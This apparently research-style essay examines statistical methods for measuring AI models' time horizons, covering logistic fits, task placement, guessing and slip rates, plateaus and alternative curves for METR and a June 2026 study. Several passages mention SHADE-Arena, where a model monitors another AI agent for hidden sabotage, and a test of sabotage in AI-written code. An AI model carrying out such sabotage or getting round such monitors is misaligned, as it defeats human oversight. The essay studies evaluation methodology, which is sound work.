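Another way to bring in outside information is to use a shared slope, which METR found to predict best. If the slope is 0.87, the average on METR's software tasks, and both clusters have equal weight, the five pairs of results in the earlier table give horizons between 41 and 49 seconds. These estimates are far more stable than the original ones, but the curve fits poorly. For the model with 95% success at 10 seconds and 1% at 4 minutes, it predicts only 78% at 10 seconds. With the slope fixed, the horizon also depends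 on the weights. If the 4-minute tasks weigh ten times as much as the 10-second tasks, this model's estimated horizon drops to 9 seconds, although it solves 95% of 10-second tasks. A shared slope also cannot show where inside a gap a particular model's success falls.

Šinkovec and colleagues advise against collecting more data just to remove separation. In 72 simulated situations, they compared Firth's penalty on the original sample with ordinary maximum likelihood on a sample enlarged until the separation disappeared. The enlarged samples averaged up to 11.8 times the original size, depending on the situation. After accounting for the extra data, the penalty was more efficient in all but four situations.

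Their new observations came from the same population as the old ones, but researchers who measure time horizons can choose which task lengths to add. More runs at 10 seconds and 4 minutes might eventually produce a stray failure or success and make the estimate finite, but they would not fill the gap between those lengths. A set of one-minute tasks would help much more. If the model solved most of them, its horizon would lie between 1 and 4 minutes, and if it failed most of them, between 10 seconds and 1 minute. This conclusion requires only the assumption that success falls as tasks get longer, not a penalty or prior.

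### Coverage in the June 2026 study

Ward and colleagues used a different and much larger set of questions, so their study doesn't share METR's shortage of short tasks. Its main horizon estimates come from short-answer benchmarks, and many of the very shortest questions are simple arithmetic. The announcement doesn't list the number of questions at each human completion time. Readers later tried to reconstruct this distribution from the study's figures and found thin coverage mainly among the questions that take humans longest.

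The only short-answer task found above half an hour comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to spot hidden sabotage by another AI agent. The task has two versions, one for monitors that read the agent's reasoning and one for monitors that see only its actions, which could be mistaken for two independent benchmarks. Its score is the share of sabotage attempts the model catches while raising false alarms on 1% of innocent cases, rather than the share of questions answered correctly. The best models already catch more than half, though the margin of error is wide.

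A single benchmark with tasks this long can have a large effect on the fit if its results are surprising. A curve with a 3-minute horizon and a slope of 1 predicts 9% success at 30 minutes. If a model fails most 30-minute questions, the curve hardly changes, because it already predicts failure. If the model succeeds on more than half, the curve has to flatten. The slope then depends heavily on whether catching sabotage at a fixed false-alarm rate is comparable with answering a maths question correctly.

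Readers also noticed that some benchmarks appeared to have the same human time for every question. One was a set of multiple-choice questions from A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, all apparently labelled as taking one minute. Even if that label is accurate, such a benchmark adds only one point to the curve, so it can't show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The slope then has to come from comparing it with other benchmarks, which differ in subject and format as well as in length. This is a milder form of the problem with METR's two sets of tasks.

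Ward and colleagues replied that the full suite has many tasks longer than half an hour, but that they left most of these out of the main estimate because they require longer answers or several turns. They report in the announcement that the growth trend is roughly the same when these tasks are included. In the discussion they added that including them mainly raises the horizons of the newest models, which do very well on tasks with several turns. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one benchmark at a time. The SHADE-Arena task and a test of sabotage in AI-written code had a strong influence, but dropping either one changed their conclusions about the trend little.

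One critic counted about seven benchmarks above half an hour in the full set and found the stable trend reassuring. However, most of the additional benchmarks let a model write code or act repeatedly, so including them improves coverage but makes the answer-only test less strict.

The authors also point out that their uncertainty estimates vary each question's human time at random to allow for errors in the labels, so in some resamples a question labelled as 20 minutes counts as more than half an hour. This is sensible, but it adds no new results on long tasks.

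The reply is much stronger for the trend than for any one model's horizon. If a suite doubles every model's estimated horizon, the growth rate doesn't change, but every horizon is wrong. The shortage of long tasks is still a limited problem for GPT-5.5, because tasks far beyond its horizon would add little if it failed them as expected. The shortage is serious for GPT-6 Astra, because the ten imaginary benchmarks that sharply cut its estimated horizon stood in for these missing tasks.

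### Where to place the tasks

The theory of optimal experimental design gives a more precise idea of which tasks are useful. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, work out the best placement for a logistic curve with one explanatory variable. Their criterion, D-optimality, minimises the joint uncertainty of the two parameters. The best design puts half of the trials where the chance of success is 82.4% and the other half where it is 17.6%. In terms of human time, these points are

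t = h × e^(−1.54/β) and t = h × e^(1.54/β).

Two lengths are used because the horizon and the slope need different evidence. Runs on tasks at the horizon have the least predictable outcomes, so they give the most information about h. But if all the tasks had that length, the slope could not be estimated. Tasks far from the horizon also give little information about the slope, because their outcomes are almost certain. The two optimal lengths are therefore far enough from the horizon to show how fast success falls, but close enough that outcomes remain uncertain. For a 3-minute horizon, they are as follows.

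| Slope | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 seconds | 66 minutes |
| 1 | 39 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 2 | 83 seconds | 6.5 minutes |

The best task lengths depend on the horizon and slope that the experiment is supposed to measure. Atkinson and Woods calculate how much efficiency researchers lose when they guess the horizon correctly but the slope wrongly. If they choose tasks for a slope of 0.5 and the true slope is 2, the efficiency is 5.7%, so they need about 17 times as many trials for the same precision. With the opposite mistake, the efficiency is 41.5% and they need 2.4 times as many. When the slope is uncertain, it is therefore safer to place tasks too close to the expected horizon than too far away.

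How much METR's gap reduces efficiency depends on the model's slope. For a slope of 1, the longer optimal length is about 22 times the shorter one, close to the ratio of 24 between 4 minutes and 10 seconds. The two-cluster suite would therefore be almost ideal for a model with a slope of 1 and a 49-second horizon. For the model with 95% and 1% success, the fitted slope is 2.37, and the best lengths would be about 18 and 66 seconds. Using 10 seconds and 4 minutes instead is 37% as efficient, so it takes 2.7 times as many runs.

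If that were the only problem, METR could make up for the gap with more runs. But the calculation assumes that the logistic curve is correct, and tasks at only two lengths can't test that assumption. Atkinson and Woods point out that a design with only as many points as parameters provides no way to check the model. To reveal a jump, or distinguish a logistic curve from a Cauchy one, a suite needs tasks at several lengths between the two optimal points.

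A suite with no short tasks is worse. When all available task lengths lie on one side of the horizon, the best design uses the nearest length and one further out, according to *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009). If a model has a 35-second horizon and a slope of 1, and the shortest available tasks take 4 minutes, even the best choice of lengths has an efficiency of about 21%, so it needs nearly five times as many runs as an unrestricted design. With a 3-minute horizon, the efficiency is 65% because 4-minute tasks are close enough to be informative.

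As a general guide, Atkinson and Woods suggest using tasks with a 15% to 85% chance of success. With a slope of 1, these tasks take about 32 seconds to 17 minutes for a 3-minute horizon, and about 5 minutes to nearly 3 hours for a 30-minute one. Within this range, new tasks are more useful than repeated runs, since most repeated runs on the same task have the same outcome. Kwa and colleagues also say that an accurate estimate requires many tasks around the horizon.

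Since nobody knows a new model's horizon in advance, Atkinson and Woods recommend working in stages where possible, starting from a rough guess, running a few trials, and then re-estimating the parameters to choose the next trials. For answer-only horizons, this could mean testing a new model on a few tasks at each length from seconds to hours, then adding more around the length where it starts to fail. The older models would have to be tested on the added tasks too, because otherwise a difference between two models' horizons might only reflect the different tasks they were given.

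## How lucky guesses and careless failures distort the curve

All the curves so far run from 100% success on the shortest tasks to 0% on the longest. Real results often cover a narrower range. A model guessing at random on four-option questions is still right about a quarter of the time. Models also sometimes fail tasks well within their ability, so their success rate levels off a little below 100%.

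Researchers who study perception use a curve with two extra parameters for these effects. In the notation of time horizons, it is

p = γ + (1 − γ − λ) σ( β (ln h − ln t) ).

The guess rate, γ (gamma), is the chance of a right answer without solving the task. The slip rate, λ (lambda), is the chance of failing a task well within the model's ability. The curve falls from 1 − λ on very short tasks to γ on very long ones, and h is the human time at which it is halfway between the two. If γ and λ are both zero, the curve is the plain logistic curve.

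### Guessing on the three-minute curve

Suppose the model in the example, whose curve has a 3-minute horizon and a slope of 1, guesses at random whenever it can't solve a question.

| Human time | Solved | Right with four options | Right with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| 1 minute | 75% | 81% | 88% |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| 6 minutes | 33% | 50% | 67% |
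| 27 minutes | 10% | 33% | 55% |

At 6 minutes the model solves a third of the questions and guesses right on a quarter of the rest, which adds another sixth. Its score is therefore 50% at 6 minutes, although it solves half the questions only at 3 minutes. In general, the score crosses 50% at

t = h / (1 − 2γ)^(1/β).

A shallower slope makes the error larger. With four options, guessing moves the 50% crossing from 3 minutes to about 4 if the slope is 2, but to 12 if the slope is 0.5. With two options, guessing keeps the score from falling below 50%, so there is no crossing.

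Fitting the plain curve to such scores makes matters worse. The curve has to fall to zero eventually, so it can match a score that stays above 25% on long tasks only by becoming shallower. The model's real horizon is 3 minutes, but at the six task lengths of the invented list, the plain curve that best fits the four-option scores has a slope of 0.66 and a horizon of 8.7 minutes. The fit to the two-option scores still gives a horizon, of about 41 minutes, and a reader could not tell from that number that it is wrong.

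### Correcting for chance

The usual correction rescales the score so that guessing counts as zero:

corrected score = (observed score − γ) / (1 − γ).

A score of 50% with four options becomes 0.25/0.75, or 33%, the share the model actually solved at 6 minutes. The formula rests on what psychologists call high-threshold theory. According to *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold Are Independent*, a study of the faintest light mice can see, this theory attributes an observer's response bias to random guessing, while the rival signal detection theory attributes it to where the observer sets the criterion for responding.

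Language models don't always guess at random. A model that can rule out two wrong answers on a four-option question guesses correctly 50% of the time, so a correction that assumes 25% is too small. A model that tends to pick the first option may do better or worse than chance, depending on how often that option is correct.

The correction also amplifies noise. The lucky guesses vary from run to run, and dividing by 1 − γ stretches that variation along with the score. For a question that the model solves at rate s, a test with guessing needs

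1 + γ / ( (1 − γ) s )

times as many runs as a test without it to estimate s with the same precision.

| Solve rate | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 10% | 4.3 times | 11 times |

The loss is greatest on hard questions, where most right answers are guesses. Corrected scores can also be negative. A model that can't solve a four-option question and guesses eight times has a 37% chance of getting at most one right, which gives a corrected score below zero. Logistic regression can't use a negative success rate, and rounding it up to zero would make the model look better than it is.

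It is therefore better to leave the scores unadjusted and include the guess rate γ in the curve. The likelihood then uses the actual successes and failures, and the curve predicts a 25% score on long four-option questions. METR did this in its 2025 comparison of domains, using a guess rate of 1/n for questions with n options, zero for free responses, and 1/1000 for the AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

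### Why answer-only tests are more exposed

In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues set the guess rate to zero for every task. They note that guessing has a 25% chance of success on some of their short multiple-choice tasks, but that ignoring this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

GPT-2 solved 40% of the short tasks, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. If all these tasks had four options, correcting for guessing would lower the scores to 20%, 53% and 93%. The real changes are smaller, because two of the five task families ask the model to fill in a word or a number. Later models solve nearly all the short tasks, so they rarely need to guess. The tasks they fail are longer, such as writing a program, and guessing hardly helps on those.

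Answer-only tests lack this protection. Multiple choice suits them because an answer takes only one token, and the questions can be hard enough to take people several minutes. A model with a 3-minute horizon then has to guess on many of the questions that determine its horizon. Even if only half the questions at each length have four options and the rest allow no guessing, the model's overall score crosses 50% at 4 minutes instead of 3.

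The announcement of the June 2026 study doesn't explain how the team handled guessing, but a reader who reconstructed part of the analysis said the study adjusted scores for chance. The right adjustment depends on the benchmark. For example, on the sabotage-detection test with a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor that raised alarms at random would catch only 1% of the sabotage.

An uncorrected guess rate would distort the growth trend less. If all models had the same slope and the mix of question types were the same at every length, guessing would multiply every crossing by the same factor. If multiple-choice questions were common at some lengths and rare at others, that factor would change as models improved.

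### One slip on an easy task

Slips hardly change the task length at which a model's success rate is 50%. With a slip rate of 2%, the example model's success rate crosses 50% at 2 minutes and 53 seconds instead of 3 minutes. But slips distort the estimate of that point when the fitted curve doesn't allow for them.

Suppose we add a seventh task to the invented list, one that takes people 1 second, such as copying a digit. The model again has eight runs.

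| Result on the 1-second task | Curve | Slope | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task left out | Plain | 1.32 | 3 min 3 s |
| 8 successes | Plain | 1.32 | 3 min 3 s |
| 7 successes | Plain | 0.90 | 2 min 37 s |
| 7 successes | With a 2% slip rate | 1.34 | 3 min 12 s |

Eight successes leave the curve unchanged, but a single failure in 56 runs reduces its slope by about a third and nearly halves the 80% time horizon, from 64 seconds to 34. Allowing for a 2% slip rate restores the slope to about its original value.

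This doesn't contradict the theory of experimental design described earlier, in which tasks far from the horizon carry little information, because that theory assumes the curve is correct. Under the plain curve fitted to the original list, the model's predicted success rate on a 1-second task is 99.9%. A task's expected information is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, so it is low when success is almost certain. But if the true slip rate is 2%, failures happen about 20 times as often as the curve predicts, and each has a large effect on the fit.

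The size of the effect follows from the log-likelihood. One run changes the slope in proportion to

(outcome − p) × (ln h − ln t),

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For a success at 1 second, the first factor is about 0.001, so the run has almost no effect. For a failure it is about −1, and the distance from the horizon multiplies it by 5.2. A failure at 1 second therefore pulls the slope down about 19 times as hard as a failure at 2 minutes. A lucky guess on a very long task works the same way from the other end, since it is a success where the curve predicts almost none.

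The same issue came up in the public discussion of the June 2026 study. A reader estimated each benchmark's influence with a weight of p(1 − p), which is largest for questions that a model gets right half the time and close to zero for those it nearly always gets right or wrong. The reader acknowledged that this weight ignores how results far from the crossing rotate the curve. When the team refitted the trend, leaving out one benchmark at a time, some of the influential benchmarks were far from the crossing, including the simple arithmetic at the short end.

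### Lapses in human observers

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone measured language models. They show a person stimuli of varying intensity, such as faint patterns, and fit a curve to the share of correct responses at each intensity. People occasionally miss even the clearest stimulus because they blink or lose concentration. Psychologists call these errors lapses.

Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give an example with six blocks of 50 trials, in which an observer chooses between two alternatives. The observer gets the first 49 trials of the easiest block right, and the fitted slope at that point is 1.045. On the last trial the observer blinks and guesses wrong, which lowers the block's score from 100% to 98% and the slope to 0.560. If the lapse rate is free to vary, the fitted lapse rate is 1.4% and the slope is 1.062, almost the same as before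 the blink.

Wichmann and Hill then simulated 672,000 datasets with lapse rates from 0 to 5% and seven different choices of stimuli. Fixing the lapse rate at zero made the estimated slope up to 30% too shallow. More trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing this error, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95% interval.

Leaving out the easy stimuli did not solve the problem either. Results at high success rates help to determine the slope, and without any stimuli above 80% success, the estimated thresholds (the counterpart of horizons) were still biased even in large samples. Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating the lapse rate along with the other parameters, but keeping it between 0 and 6%. With this method, the estimates were essentially unbiased from 480 trials upwards. The estimated lapse rate was not very accurate, since lapses are rare, but Wichmann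 and Hill accept this because the purpose of estimating it is to reduce bias in the slope and threshold.

Their advice should apply to time horizons, with one reservation. A person's lapses are more or less random, so another trial usually goes better. But a model may fail the same easy question every time because the answer key is wrong or the scoring program rejects the format of its reply. Eight failures on such a question then come from a single fault.

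Wrong answer keys may already have affected some estimates. On GPQA Diamond, o3-mini had a long horizon and a shallow slope, and METR lists label errors as a possible cause. METR (2026) also warns that if faulty tasks capped all models' scores at 98%, every model's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

### METR's test on Claude Opus 4.6

In 2026, METR tested how much failures on easy tasks affect its own estimates. It changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes and refitted the curve. The 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had only improved. The 80% time horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

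The ratio between the two horizons implies that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. The 50% horizon moves because Opus 4.6's horizon is close to the edge of the suite's range of task lengths, as with the regularization mistake. In the seven-task list, which has tasks on both sides of the horizon, the slip made the horizon shorter instead. METR found a substantial drop in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6. Among answer-only results, GPT-6 Astra's are the most similar to Opus 4.6's, so slips on easy questions could account for some of its 2.5-hour estimate.

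METR's test probably overstates the effect of slips, because a 15-minute software task is not trivial. The original fit for Opus 4.6 predicts failure in about 9% of runs at that length, and even the steeper curve predicts 3% or 4%. Some of the failures that METR erased were therefore due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than to slips. METR also reports that dropping its 66 tasks of under a minute changes horizons by less than 10%. This suggests the failures that affected the horizons were mostly on tasks of 1 to 15 minutes.

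A gentler alternative, which METR calls a reliability ceiling, multiplies the plain curve's predictions by 0.995. This is equivalent to a guess rate of zero and a slip rate of 0.5%. METR based the figure loosely on human reliability research, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, and says it did not consider the exact value carefully.

The ceiling limits how much a single failure can count. Under the plain curve, a failure adds ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, where p is the predicted success rate. This term is −2.3 if p is 90% and −6.9 if p is 99.9%, and it falls without limit as p approaches 100%. With the ceiling, it never falls below −5.3. METR also tried minimising the squared error instead of maximising the likelihood, in which case a failure adds at most 1 to the total error.

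METR's figures imply that the ceiling shortens Opus 4.6's 50% horizon only to a little over 11 hours and lengthens its 80% horizon from about 70 minutes to 77. In cross-validation, the curve with the ceiling predicted omitted results about as well as the plain one. Slips may still matter despite this small change. Wichmann and Hill found that fixing the lapse rate works only if the true rate is within about one percentage point of the chosen value. If Opus 4.6 slips on 3% of easy tasks, a ceiling of 99.5% would leave much of the distortion.

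### Telling slips from ordinary failures

A failure on a short task isn't necessarily careless. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, a study in which subjects judged the rate of flashes and beeps, counts errors as lapses only if they persist where the curve has levelled off. Errors on the easiest stimuli don't qualify by themselves, because even those stimuli may be hard enough to cause genuine mistakes. A reader of the June 2026 study gave a possible example for language models. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 reportedly can't count down reliably while replacing each multiple of 7 with a word, even for numbers below 100. That looks more like a task that is hard for models but easy for people than like carelessness.

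For a horizon of a few minutes, there may be no tasks short enough to separate slips from ordinary failures. With a 3-minute horizon and a slope of 1, the plain curve predicts 5% failures at 10 seconds, so failing one 10-second question in 20 isn't evidence of slips. The predicted failure rate drops to 0.5% only at tasks that take people 0.9 seconds. With a slope of 2, it reaches 0.5% at 13 seconds, but a researcher who doesn't know the slip rate can't be sure of the slope either.

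The study of mice estimated lapses using lights about 16 times as bright as those used to find the threshold (a difference of 1.2 log units). At that brightness, performance had nearly levelled off. An answer-only test could similarly include questions that supply the answer, so that the model only has to copy it in the required format. Failures on these questions would measure formatting errors without any assumption about the slope. Finding wrong answer keys would still require checking the easy questions that strong models fail.

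## When success does not fall smoothly with human time

Guess rates and slip rates change where a success curve starts and ends. In between, the log-odds of success on a logistic curve fall by the same amount each time task length doubles, so going from 3 to 6 minutes lowers them as much as going from 3 to 6 hours. METR's results for agents and the answer-only results both depart from this pattern at task lengths of a few minutes.

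### A plateau between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a steady rate. Their first model keeps the shared slope but replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

log-odds = a − β f(log₂ t)

Here a is the AI's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AIs. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve built from short polynomial pieces that can rise at varying rates but never fall. All 26 AIs share the same f. METR also tried monotone splines but fitted a separate one for each AI. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate fits are probably why METR's splines did no better than the logistic curve.

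Their second model is a form of item response theory. Each task has its own difficulty, which is the sum of three terms: f, a random amount shared by its task family, and a random amount specific to the task. The family term serves the same purpose as METR's family weights. The model also allows for repeated runs tending to agree. It predicts success at a given human time by averaging over the difficulties that tasks of that length can have.

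In both models, difficulty barely changes across tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises almost linearly with the log of human time. A METR task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore, on average, only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian tested both models by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Both had lower error than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. The improvement came largely from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these AIs lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. The strongest AIs' curves hardly changed. For most individual AIs, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the new models comes from the pooled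 results.

An earlier reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found little curvature in the relation between difficulty and log human time. That finding is compatible with the plateau, which is easy to miss because it covers only about four of the roughly 17 doublings between METR's shortest and longest tasks, and because difficulty varies so much among tasks of equal length. Nguyen and Fithian also find that a straight line works well over the whole suite.

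The plateau's lower edge is uncertain because METR has few tasks between 15 seconds and 4 minutes. The spline also can't fall, so if 10-minute tasks were actually easier for AIs than 3-minute tasks, it would still show a flat stretch there.

### How a plateau misplaces the horizon

An invented example shows how a plateau affects the horizon. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 1 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where they fall by only 0.2 per unit. Model B is slightly better than model A, with log-odds 0.4 higher at every task length.

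| Human time | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 94% | 96% |
| 31 seconds | 81% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 52% | 62% |
| 8 minutes | 46% | 56% |
| 30 minutes | 39% | 49% |
| 2 hours | 14% | 19% |
| 7.5 hours | 4% | 6% |

Model A's success rate crosses 50% at 3 minutes and 18 seconds, and model B's at about 24 minutes. B's horizon is more than seven times as long, although its success rate is never more than about 10 percentage points higher. In general, if log-odds rise by d and the curve has a local slope of b, the horizon grows by a factor of

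e^(d/b).

A gain of 0.4 multiplies the horizon by 7.4 when b = 0.2, but by only 1.5 when b = 1. On a completely flat plateau, the smallest gain could move the horizon from one end to the other.

With equal numbers of tasks at the seven lengths, an ordinary logistic fit gives a horizon of about 6 minutes for A, which is too long, and about 11 minutes for B, which is too short. The fitted curve has a single slope of about 0.59, between the slopes of the steep parts and the plateau. This is too steep for the plateau, so the fit pulls every crossing there towards the middle.

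The fitted horizons do reflect the gap in ability better than the true crossings, since 11 minutes is only about twice 6 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found something similar in the real data. When they converted their estimates of ability into minutes with a simple rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996. Their own corrected horizons matched less well. METR's method therefore seems to rank and space the AIs sensibly, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

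Because of the plateau, equal ratios of time don't represent equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They recommend also plotting each AI's success rate at fixed task lengths, such as 4 minutes, 15 minutes and 1 hour. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes lie close together in such a plot.

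GPT-5.5's answer-only horizon of 3 minutes falls within the range of METR's plateau, as does most of the 15 to 40 minute range judged likely for GPT-6 Astra. But METR's tasks are for agents that can reason in writing, so the plateau may not apply to answer-only tests. It may even be specific to METR's suite. If most of the suite's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes require the same basic skill in operating a computer, that skill could matter more than their length. A plateau also couldn't explain away Astra's progress, because Astra's scores rose by much more than the small gain in the example, nearly doubling on competition mathematics.

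### A dip near five minutes in answer-only results

In the public discussion of the June 2026 study, a reader pointed out that in the answer-only results, Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks of less than a minute and on tasks of about an hour, but poorly on tasks of about 5 minutes. No curve that only falls can reproduce this pattern, which makes it stranger than a plateau.

A rise in success at longer human times also undermines the definition of the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian define the 50% time horizon as the one human time at which success equals 50%, which requires success to fall throughout. If success falls below 50% and later rises above it, it equals 50% at two or more human times, but a logistic fit still returns a single horizon. Suppose a model solves 90% of 30-second tasks, 25% of 5-minute tasks and 65% of 1-hour tasks, with equal weight on each length. The best logistic curve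 has a slope of 0.21 and a horizon of about 40 minutes. Without the 1-hour tasks, the horizon is 2 minutes and 19 seconds.

The main explanation in the discussion was that the apparent recovery comes entirely from the sabotage-detection test, the only short-answer task above half an hour. That test is one of 32 benchmarks, so it affects the real fit much less than the 1-hour tasks affect the fit in the example. But a high score on it does not show that Opus 4.7 can solve typical one-hour problems without written reasoning.

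Differences between subjects could produce the same pattern. METR found that agents' horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than their horizons for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. If the 5-minute questions in a suite come mainly from a model's weak subjects and the 1-hour questions from its strong ones, its overall success rate can rise with length even if it falls with length within each subject. Ward and colleagues' benchmarks cover many subjects, and some have only a narrow range of human times, so this could happen in their data.

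Human time may also be a poor guide to how hard a question is for a model to answer in a single run of the network. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall. A person may need a long time to find an obscure fact that a model has memorised. Combining several facts is harder for a model. One reader explained that a network processes information through a fixed sequence of layers, so it can combine two facts in one run only if it can retrieve them in the right order. If the second fact is available only in an earlier layer than the first, the model can know both and still fail. The reader was discussing multi-step recall in general, not Opus 4.7's dip, but the same constraint could make some questions that people answer quickly harder for a model than questions that take people longer.

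More long benchmarks would show whether the recovery is real, and separate curves for each subject would show whether the mix of subjects creates it. If difficulty depends on how many facts a model has to combine, a more flexible curve in human time would describe the dip without explaining it.

### Curves that METR tried

In 2026, METR compared a wide range of curves on its own data. Apart from the versions of the logistic curve described earlier, the curves are based on the following assumptions.

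| Method | Assumption about success |
|---|---|
| Cauchy curve | Falls symmetrically on the log scale, but approaches 0% and 100% very slowly |
| Weibull curve | Falls like survival in a population, with a risk of failure that can change over time |
| Least squares | Follows a logistic or Cauchy curve, fitted by squared error instead of likelihood |
| Local regression | Is roughly straight over short stretches, and may rise or fall |
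| Isotonic fit | Never rises with human time |
| Monotone spline | Never rises with human time, and changes smoothly |
| Rolling average | Is similar for tasks within a factor of two in length |

The Cauchy curve replaces the logistic function with

p = ½ + arctan(x)/π, where x = β (ln h − ln t).

The Weibull curve is

p = exp( −(t/s)^k ),

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. Both have two parameters, like the logistic curve. The next table shows how they differ when all three have a 50% time horizon of 3 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 45 seconds.

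| Human time | Logistic | Cauchy | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99.4% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 seconds | 95% | 89% | 94% |
| 45 seconds | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 minutes | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 10% | 0.03% |

The curves differ most for very short and very long tasks. A failure on a 1-second task is about 11 times as likely under the Cauchy curve as under the logistic one, so it shifts the Cauchy fit much less. A success on a 1-hour task is almost impossible under the Weibull curve, so even one or two would change that fit substantially.

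Apart from least squares, the other methods in the first table don't impose one formula on the whole range. METR's local regression estimates success at each length from the nearest half of the data, giving more weight to closer tasks. An isotonic fit averages neighbouring lengths wherever success would otherwise rise with length. For the invented dip, it would keep 90% at 30 seconds and assign 45%, the average of 25% and 65%, to both 5 minutes and 1 hour. The horizon would then lie between 30 seconds and 5 minutes, but the isotonic assumption alone couldn't place it more precisely. METR's spline has 15 knots, the points where its pieces join, so it is much more flexible than the two-parameter curves.

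The choice of method affected Claude Opus 4.6's estimates the most. Reasonable methods gave it 50% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% time horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Most alternative methods shortened recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many lengthened their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. The estimates generally stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals.

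METR published most of the individual estimates only as charts, but a few can be worked out from other numbers it published. The Weibull curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 11 hours and 10 minutes, 7% shorter than the logistic curve does. The Weibull curve, the logistic curve and local regression all put the model's 80% horizon at 68 to 70 minutes. The shared-slope logistic curve makes a larger difference, as described earlier, so the shape of the curve can matter less than how freely its slope can vary.

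In METR's cross-validation, local regression, the Weibull curve and several versions of the logistic curve with separate slopes predicted nearly as well as the shared-slope logistic curve. METR does not list the Cauchy curve, least squares, the isotonic fit, the spline or the rolling average among these close methods, so they probably predicted less well. This is weak evidence against them, since METR did not spend much time on each method and says that some may not be set up in the best way.

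More flexible methods can follow a plateau or a dip, but when fitted to one model's results they also follow noise. They are also less reliable near the edge of the data. When METR added random errors to the human times, the local regression for Opus 4.6 sometimes never reached 50%, so it gave no horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's shared spline avoids some of these problems by using all 26 AIs to estimate one shape. That works only if the same task lengths are unusually hard or easy for all of them, which is less certain in an answer-only suite, where models may have memorised different facts.

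### The half-life curve

The choice of curve can also express a theory of why longer tasks are harder. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate is then

p = 2^(−t/h).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% time horizon h as the half-life. An agent with a half-life of 3 minutes succeeds on 50% of 3-minute tasks, 25% of 6-minute tasks and 6% of 12-minute tasks. The formula has one parameter, whereas the logistic curve has two.

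Ord reasons that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of two equal halves, its chance of completing both is 25%. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the success rate. The number of steps the task is divided into doesn't matter, because six 10-minute subtasks carry the same total risk as one 60-minute task.

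Under the theory, the 80% time horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues report that models' 80% horizons are generally 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons, which suggests that success falls more gradually than the half-life curve predicts. Ord compared half-life curves with the data by eye, found that they fitted about as well as METR's curves overall, and called for a formal test.

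Human success rates fit the theory poorly. People succeeded on about half of METR's tasks at 1.5 hours and on more than 20% at 12 hours. With a half-life of 1.5 hours, 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the predicted success rate is 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the rate each time the task length doubles, instead of every 1.5 hours.) People may do better than predicted because they notice and repair their mistakes. Another possible reason is that the results combine people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early, so results on long tasks mostly reflect the stronger ones.

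### The hardest subtask

A different theory leads to the logistic curve itself. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* starts from the idea that a longer task is more likely to contain an especially hard subtask, and that an agent succeeds if it can handle the hardest one. In the post's toy version, a task draws one random number for each unit of its length, the model draws a number of its own for each unit of its ability, and the model succeeds if it has the largest number. A model with m draws facing a task with n draws has a success rate of

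m / (m + n),

because each draw is equally likely to be the largest. If n is proportional to human time, this is exactly a logistic curve with a slope of 1.

The slopes fitted to METR's original data are fairly close to this. They range from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, and most are somewhat below 1. The post suggests that they fall short because of errors in the human times, which flatten the curve. The slope for people is much shallower, at 0.56.

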